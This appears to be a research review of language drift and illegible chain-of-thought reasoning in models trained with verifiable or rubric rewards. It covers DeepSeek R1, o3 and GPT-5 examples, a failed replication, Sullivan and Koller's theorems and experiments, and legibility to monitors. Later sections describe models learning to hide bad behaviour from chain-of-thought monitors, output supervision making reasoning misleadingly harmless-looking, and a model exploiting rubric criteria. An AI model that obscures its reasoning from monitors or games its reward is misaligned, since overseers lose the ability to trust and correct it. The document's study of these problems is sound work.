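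On single attempts at AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1, the readable model, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero (79.8% against 77.9%), although its training also differed in other ways. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 86.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the higher figure comes from a majority vote over several answers to each problem, so the gap doesn't show that readability lowers accuracy.

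The language reward can't detect nonsense in the right language. A chain consisting of "table table table" would receive full marks for English.

### Odd words in OpenAI's models

Later reports describe reasoning that stays in English but uses words in strange ways. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (roughly, "Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises the observations of Bronson Schoen, who reads models' chains of thought at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works closely with OpenAI. During training, "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became far more common than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their normal meaning a third of the time, and that their meaning is otherwise too vague to determine.

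"Craft" is the easiest to interpret. In phrases such as "let's craft message to final", it seems to mean turning the private reasoning into an answer for the user. "Illusions" is harder. In one chain, "disclaimer illusions" appears in the middle of a solution to a mathematics problem, and the solution then continues as before.

A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage that the evaluation organisation METR found when it tested GPT-5. The passage includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a clear remark about the final steps of the code.

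Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes the chain of thought towards standard English. This is consistent with a reward for correct answers, but the reports are mostly short excerpts, which don't show how common such passages are. Their frequency is also hard to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes problems with reproducing the behaviour in open models and with using language models to judge legibility.

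### Whether the unreadable passages help

If the illegible passages help the model reason, removing them should make it less accurate. Jose (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller, accuracy fell considerably when the illegible passages were removed.

Part of Jose's evidence has since failed to replicate. Jose collected three replies from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 100 difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. Higher scores in the table mean less legible reasoning.

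| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Replies scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the second host, the gibberish disappeared and the answers improved, so the original host had probably misconfigured the model. For the questions with the least legible reasoning in the original run, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the second host. Jose accepted that the hosting problem had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims.

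Jose still argues that models get some use out of illegible text, even if readable reasoning would serve them better. nostalgebraist had meant only that the gibberish didn't help more than readable text could, but also suspects, without having tested it, that it was no better than no text at all. Deleting a passage tests only the second claim. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 replies to each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had almost no overall correlation, though on many individual questions more legible reasoning was noticeably more or less likely to be correct.

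A deletion test also can't show that the words carry information. A model does more computation for every token it writes, so a shorter chain could lower accuracy even if the deleted words meant nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *is ai reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that reasoning text improves accuracy but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model.

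Unreadable text can carry information. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read but models can use almost as well as the original. But o3's repeated "disclaim" is hard to explain as efficient shorthand. The commenter who quoted it thinks o3's wording gradually changed because nothing kept it close to human writing.

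### How much drift each kind of training permits

Sullivan and Koller tried to establish when a reward for correct answers causes language drift. They leave out simple repetition and concentrate on new ways of writing that are still coherent. For a model $\pi$, they define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P(z,y\mid x)$ is the probability that a person given the prompt $x$ would write the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$. Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs only need it to exist and to give every possible text some probability, however small.

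They prove that drift can grow without limit while the reward for correct answers never falls. The proof imagines a perfect solver that writes the reasoning people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer. It mixes the original model $\pi_0$ with this solver, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

As $n$ grows, the reward rises. Almost everything a person might write becomes less and less probable, so the drift tends to infinity.

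If supervised training never raises a model's average loss on a fixed distribution of training text, the model must keep giving that text a reasonable probability. Because the training text overlaps with human writing, the model can't drift completely away from human writing.

However, this limit can be enormous, because it is at least about as large as the biggest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training distribution. If a single passage is $10^{50}$ times as likely in human writing as in the training distribution, the limit is around $10^{50}$ nats, and a model could write only gibberish and remain far below it.

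Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that these results concern what training permits, not what it usually does. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift occurs mainly on new kinds of task. If the original model can already solve a problem some of the time, training only has to make those solutions more frequent. Otherwise, it has to find new behaviour, which may bring new wording.

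### Whether limiting drift limits reward

Sullivan and Koller's most worrying theorem is that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They take this to suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without making the most advanced models perform worse.

The proof depends on the final answer. A model earns the highest possible reward only if it always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, and by this definition a model has infinite drift if it assigns zero probability to anything a person might write. Every model with finite drift therefore earns less than the highest reward. Mixing in a little of the perfect solver would increase its reward, so the best model within any drift limit can improve only by exceeding that limit.

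This proof doesn't require any change in the prose, because drift has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

(The prompt $x$ is left out for brevity.) The first part compares the reasoning, and the second compares the answers that follow it. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. The table compares models that write reasoning exactly like people's but give fewer wrong answers with one that writes gibberish 10% of the time.

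| Model | Correct answers | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and answers as people do | 90% | 0 |
| Human prose, fewer errors | 99% | 0.14 |
| Human prose, fewer errors | 99.9% | 0.37 |
| Human prose, fewer errors | 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| Gibberish in a tenth of cases, always followed by the right answer | 91% | 0.11 |

By this measure, a model with perfect prose and 99% accuracy has drifted further than the model that writes gibberish. Each additional tenfold reduction in errors adds about 0.23 nats to the drift, so a model that makes no errors has infinite drift.

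The theorem would be false if the definition covered only the reasoning, because a model could reproduce human reasoning exactly and then always give the right answer, earning the highest reward without any drift.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people can't solve, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words to mean something else.

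That argument leaves out the most desirable outcome, which is new and correct reasoning in plain English. Such reasoning has a very low probability under the human distribution because people haven't thought of it, not because they couldn't read it. This kind of drift changes what the model says without making it harder to monitor.

A real model might still need unusual language to solve difficult problems. It has a limited amount of computation per token, so shorthand that people can't follow could be useful. The proof doesn't address this because it allows any probabilities, including those of a solver that needs no reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on the question and plan to add one. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with the theorem, but the reward slightly lowered measured coding scores.

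### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

Their experiment instead compared reward training (RLVR) with supervised training. They trained base versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with 1 billion weights, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Supervised training used the solutions, while RLVR used only the final answers. They ran each combination of model and training method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

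To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought at ten evenly spaced points, from the beginning to nine tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-trained models read each fragment without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. For example, a reader who sees that someone spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens can predict a total of $16.

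The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the area between the two legibility curves. A negative area means that RLVR reasoning was less legible than supervised reasoning. "Matched" compares versions with similar accuracy. In the last column, the readers are the other four runs of the same model and training method.

| Model | Correct, RLVR | Correct, supervised | Legibility, best versions | Legibility, matched | Legibility to other runs |
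|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Qwen had less to learn than Llama and Gemma. Before training, it often answered correctly and then went on to invent and answer more questions. When it did this, its first answer was right 41% of the time, but the reward depended on its last answer. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Before training, Llama and Gemma solved only 8% and 3% of the problems, even when either the first or the last answer counted. The results fit the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift, but Qwen is the only model for which the task was not new, and it differs from the others in many ways.

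Converting the areas to percentage points depends on the spacing of the points on the curve. If they are one unit apart, −0.24 is an average difference of two to three percentage points. If they are a tenth apart, it is about 27 points. The one-unit spacing is more likely, because with the smaller spacing Qwen's +0.56 would mean an average gap of more than 60 points, which is hard to reconcile with the shortest fragments containing almost no information about the answer.

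The comparison also doesn't show that legibility fell during reward training, because it compares two trained models with each other and not with the original. Supervised training taught one model to write like the GSM8K solutions, a style the readers probably knew, so that model may have become more legible while the reward-trained one stayed about the same. Matching for accuracy doesn't remove this problem.

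The published examples are mild. Asked about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, the reward-trained Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct discounted price. In another reasoning chain it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Both are readable, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in their experiment is as illegible as the passage from GPT-5.

They confirmed that the models used the content of their reasoning by replacing each chain with one of similar length from a different question. In the reward-trained Llama runs they list, this lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.59 to 0.69. Deleting text couldn't have shown this, because it would also have left the model fewer tokens to compute with.

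In the last column, reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following each other's reasoning than the supervised runs were, which suggests that separate runs learned to write their reasoning differently. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on the same data will be a good monitor. Qwen's reward-trained runs, in contrast, were much better at following each other's reasoning.

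### Rewards based on a checklist

Many tasks, such as writing a story, have no answer that a program can check. Developers increasingly train models on these tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score the text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding these scores can also make writing worse, even though the scoring model is given the full text.

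One study trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write short stories. The standard method scored each story against the whole rubric at once. The study's alternative had a frozen copy of the original model compare eight stories in pairs, and rewarded each story according to how many of the other seven it beat. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always received half the weight.

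| Model | Repetition score | Share of original entropy | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.51 | – | – |
| Standard rubric reward | 13.58 | 73% | 57.5% |
| Pairwise rewards with a curriculum | 7.52 | 93% | 73.9% |

The preferences in the table come from GPT-5.2. Three professional annotators also preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

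The standard reward increased repetition and sometimes led to stray non-English tokens in the stories. In one story, a reporter had covered small-town oddities for "_+#", where a length of time should be. The new method brought repetition below its original level. Motwani and colleagues suggest that changing the criteria gives the model less time to exploit any one of them. When they trained on a single criterion, that criterion's score kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

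The paper reports repetition scores only for these three models, so it isn't clear whether the comparisons or the changing criteria made the difference. Both training methods used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, yet repetition still rose under the standard reward. Adding a KL penalty to limit how much the new method changed the model cut its win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the original model, though a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

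### Separating the reasoning from the reply

If only the reply has to be readable, a developer could let the reasoning become unreadable and have a separate module write the reply. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* asks whether a model could reason in any language, including computer code, and have the result translated for the user. Freezing the writing module's weights would keep training on the reward from degrading its language, as the frozen decoder was meant to do in latent-action networks.

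Whether a frozen writer model would keep the reasoning readable depends on which output is rewarded. If a program checks the reasoning model's own answer, the writer has no influence on the reasoning, which can still become unreadable. If the program checks the writer's output, the reasoning has to contain something the writer can understand. But a clear answer on the last line would be enough, even after several pages of gibberish.

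Training the writer at the same time would be riskier, because the two models could develop private meanings for words, as the networks in Lee and colleagues' translation game did with "punk". A frozen writer makes this harder, as a frozen listener did in Lazaridou and colleagues' guessing game.

DeepSeek used different rewards, instead of different models, to separate DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought from its final summary. The helpfulness score covered only the summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. The language-consistency reward applied to the chain of thought, and the harmlessness score covered both.

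OpenAI found that penalising bad behaviour in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide that behaviour, and proposed judging only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that the reasoning can become misleading even then, in two ways. A model that learns to write harmless-looking replies may apply the same style to its reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning may also make a harmless-looking reply more likely, in which case the reward reinforces both.

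Using separate weights for the reasoning would prevent the first effect but not the second, because the reward for the output would still multiply the reasoning term in the policy gradient at the start of this section. To prevent the second effect, a developer would have to apply the reward for the reply's style only to the reply's tokens. The paper also proposes a mitigation for each effect.

This spillover could make reasoning more readable, since a model that learns to write plain replies may also reason in plainer language. But monitoring requires reasoning that is informative as well as fluent, and reasoning that only looks harmless is worse for monitoring than reasoning that is obviously strange.

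When one model writes both the reasoning and the reply, the reply may also become harder to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* compared frontier models' conversational replies with paraphrases of them. The originals contained more rare word combinations, more nouns used as verbs, and more relative clauses without "that", all of which can slow readers down. The differences were smaller in essays and varied between models. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that training for mathematics, code and reasoning creates "a pressure for information density rather than successful communication".

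Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means "Only owners can merge." The original is grammatical and a programmer could probably work it out, but with more effort than it should take. Neither source isolates the effect of a correctness reward on such sentences, so other parts of training may also be responsible.
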